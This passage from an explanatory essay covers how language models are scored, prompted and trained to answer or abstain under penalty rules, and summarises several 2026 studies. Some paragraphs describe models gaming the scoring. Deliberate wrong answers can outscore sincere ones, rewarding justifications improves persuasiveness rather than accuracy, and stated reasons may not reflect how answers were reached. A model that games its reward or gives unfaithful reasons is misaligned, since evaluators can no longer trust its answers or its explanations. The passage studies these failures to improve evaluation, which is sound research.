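Adding one point for each right answer solves the problem. The sincere answer now averages −0.24 + 0.6 = 0.36, while the deliberate mistake still scores 0. If we treat the model as answering whenever the threshold is below its stated confidence, this combined score is an average of the penalty rule over every threshold from 0 to 1, with more weight on the lower ones. But the bonus has to be large enough. If the Brier score counts double and the bonus stays at one point, a model with a 40 percent chance of being right averages 0.4 − 0.48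 = −0.08 for a sincere answer, so the deliberate mistake scores higher again.

Scoring stated reasons carries a similar risk. If a model earns points only for a convincing justification, training will improve its justifications whether or not its answers improve. Its stated reasons also may not be the ones that determined its answer, as Freedman and Toni's experiment with pairs of options suggests. A record of which pages the model opened is harder to fake. Even if it doesn't affect the score, it helps developers decide what to fix. The model loses as many points for giving the wrong hours from the altered website as for giving an outdated deadline from memory, but only the second error shows that it needs to check more often.

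### Telling models the payoffs

An evaluator can announce a scoring rule without training the model on it. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, did this with a prompt that offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if *q*, the probability of being right, is above 0.7, because *q* − (1 − *q*) must be more than 0.4. The prompt also asks for the model's confidence and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The researchers cite Williamson's knowledge norm as a motivation for including them.

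The researchers tested GPT-5 mini on questions that were often about obscure people and things. With no special instructions, it answered 97 percent of them, and 53 percent of its answers were false. With the full prompt, it answered 56 percent, and 36 percent of its answers were false. When the researchers had it guess the answers it had withheld, they found that the prompt had held back 64 percent of its wrong answers and only 19 percent of its right ones. The prompt had less effect without the principles, as the model then answered 68 percent of the questions, and 42 percent of its answers were false.

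However, GPT-5 mini averaged about 0.34 points per question under the announced payoffs, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by never answering. When simply told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the model answered only 29 percent of the questions. This would have earned it about 0.45 points per question, but it also withheld more than half of its right answers.

The model doesn't seem to have calculated from the payoffs when to answer. In a related test, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, so that answering was worthwhile only with a better than 99 percent chance of being right. The share of false answers barely changed, from 41.8 to 42.5 percent. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 reduced that share to 28.5 percent, but the model still gave about two-thirds of the right answers it could have given. With those payoffs it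 should have always abstained, since a right answer earned only 1 point.

### Training on the penalty rule

If announcing the rule isn't enough, developers can use it as the reward in training. An early attempt produced a model that behaved much the same whatever the threshold in the prompt. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to a detail of the training method. The method generates a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread.

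Suppose half the responses in a group are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1 point, the normalized scores are +1 for the right ones and −1 for the wrong ones. With a penalty of 9 points, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the normalized scores are still +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size. Most groups had only one or two distinct scores, so the model received very little information about what the threshold meant.

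He and colleagues left out the division and kept the largest penalties from dominating training. As the stated threshold rose from 10 to 90 percent, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68 to 81 percent. Training can therefore make a model more careful when mistakes carry larger penalties, but this model's accuracy at the 90 percent threshold still fell well short of 90 percent.

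A disposition that a model learns in this way may also be fragile. Moon trained a model with 7 billion parameters on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 50 and 90 percent. At 75 percent, a threshold not used in training, the model answered only 1 percent of questions. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to at least 93 percent. Training on four thresholds made the model's responses to new ones more orderly, but adding that sentence still had the same effect. An evaluator who used only the original wording could have mistaken the low answer rate for a settled habit of caution.

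Ordinary users almost never state a confidence threshold, so evaluators also need to know how models behave without one. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore tests products that search documents before answering, and deducts 4 points for a wrong answer without disclosing the penalty to them. This penalty is equivalent to a threshold of 80 percent.

### The norm that models apply to speakers

Models learn from human writing, so they might already have picked up a norm of assertion that developers could build on. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models for such a norm with sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", a version of Moore's paradox about belief rather than knowledge. Most of the models recognized that such sentences are odd. The models were much more willing to accept one when the speaker was only reading the first half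 aloud from a worksheet, so they were not just reacting to the words.

The researchers then described a speaker, Robin, in 12 situations and asked the models how likely she was to say various things in each. The most revealing situations are those in which her evidence and beliefs conflict. Suppose Robin has seen engineering reports that a glass walkway is safe, but can't shake the belief that it isn't. The belief norm, that people should assert only what they believe, permits her to say that it isn't safe. The evidence norm, that people should assert only what they have good evidence for, rules that out but permits her to say, "It's safe, but I don't believe it is." Three of the four families of models fitted the belief norm better. The fourth, K2, fitted both norms equally well when the models reasoned before answering.

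This is limited evidence about which norm the models accept. Zheng and colleagues asked what Robin was *likely* to say, and people often say what they believe despite the evidence, whether or not they should. The study did not test the knowledge norm. The models were also inconsistent. When they had to infer Robin's situation from the odd sentence, they often chose one in which their own earlier ratings implied she would not have said it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

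Still, the result is a reason not to rely on whatever norm a model has picked up from its training data. A belief norm permits confident falsehoods. If that norm governed a model's answers, a developer could make them comply just by making the model more confident, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma without adding to its knowledge. The same concern applies when one model grades another, as happens in many tests. Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct. A grader that also accepted sincere belief as enough would pass the man who decided on a whim that a mushroom was edible, so its instructions need to specify what counts as good evidence.
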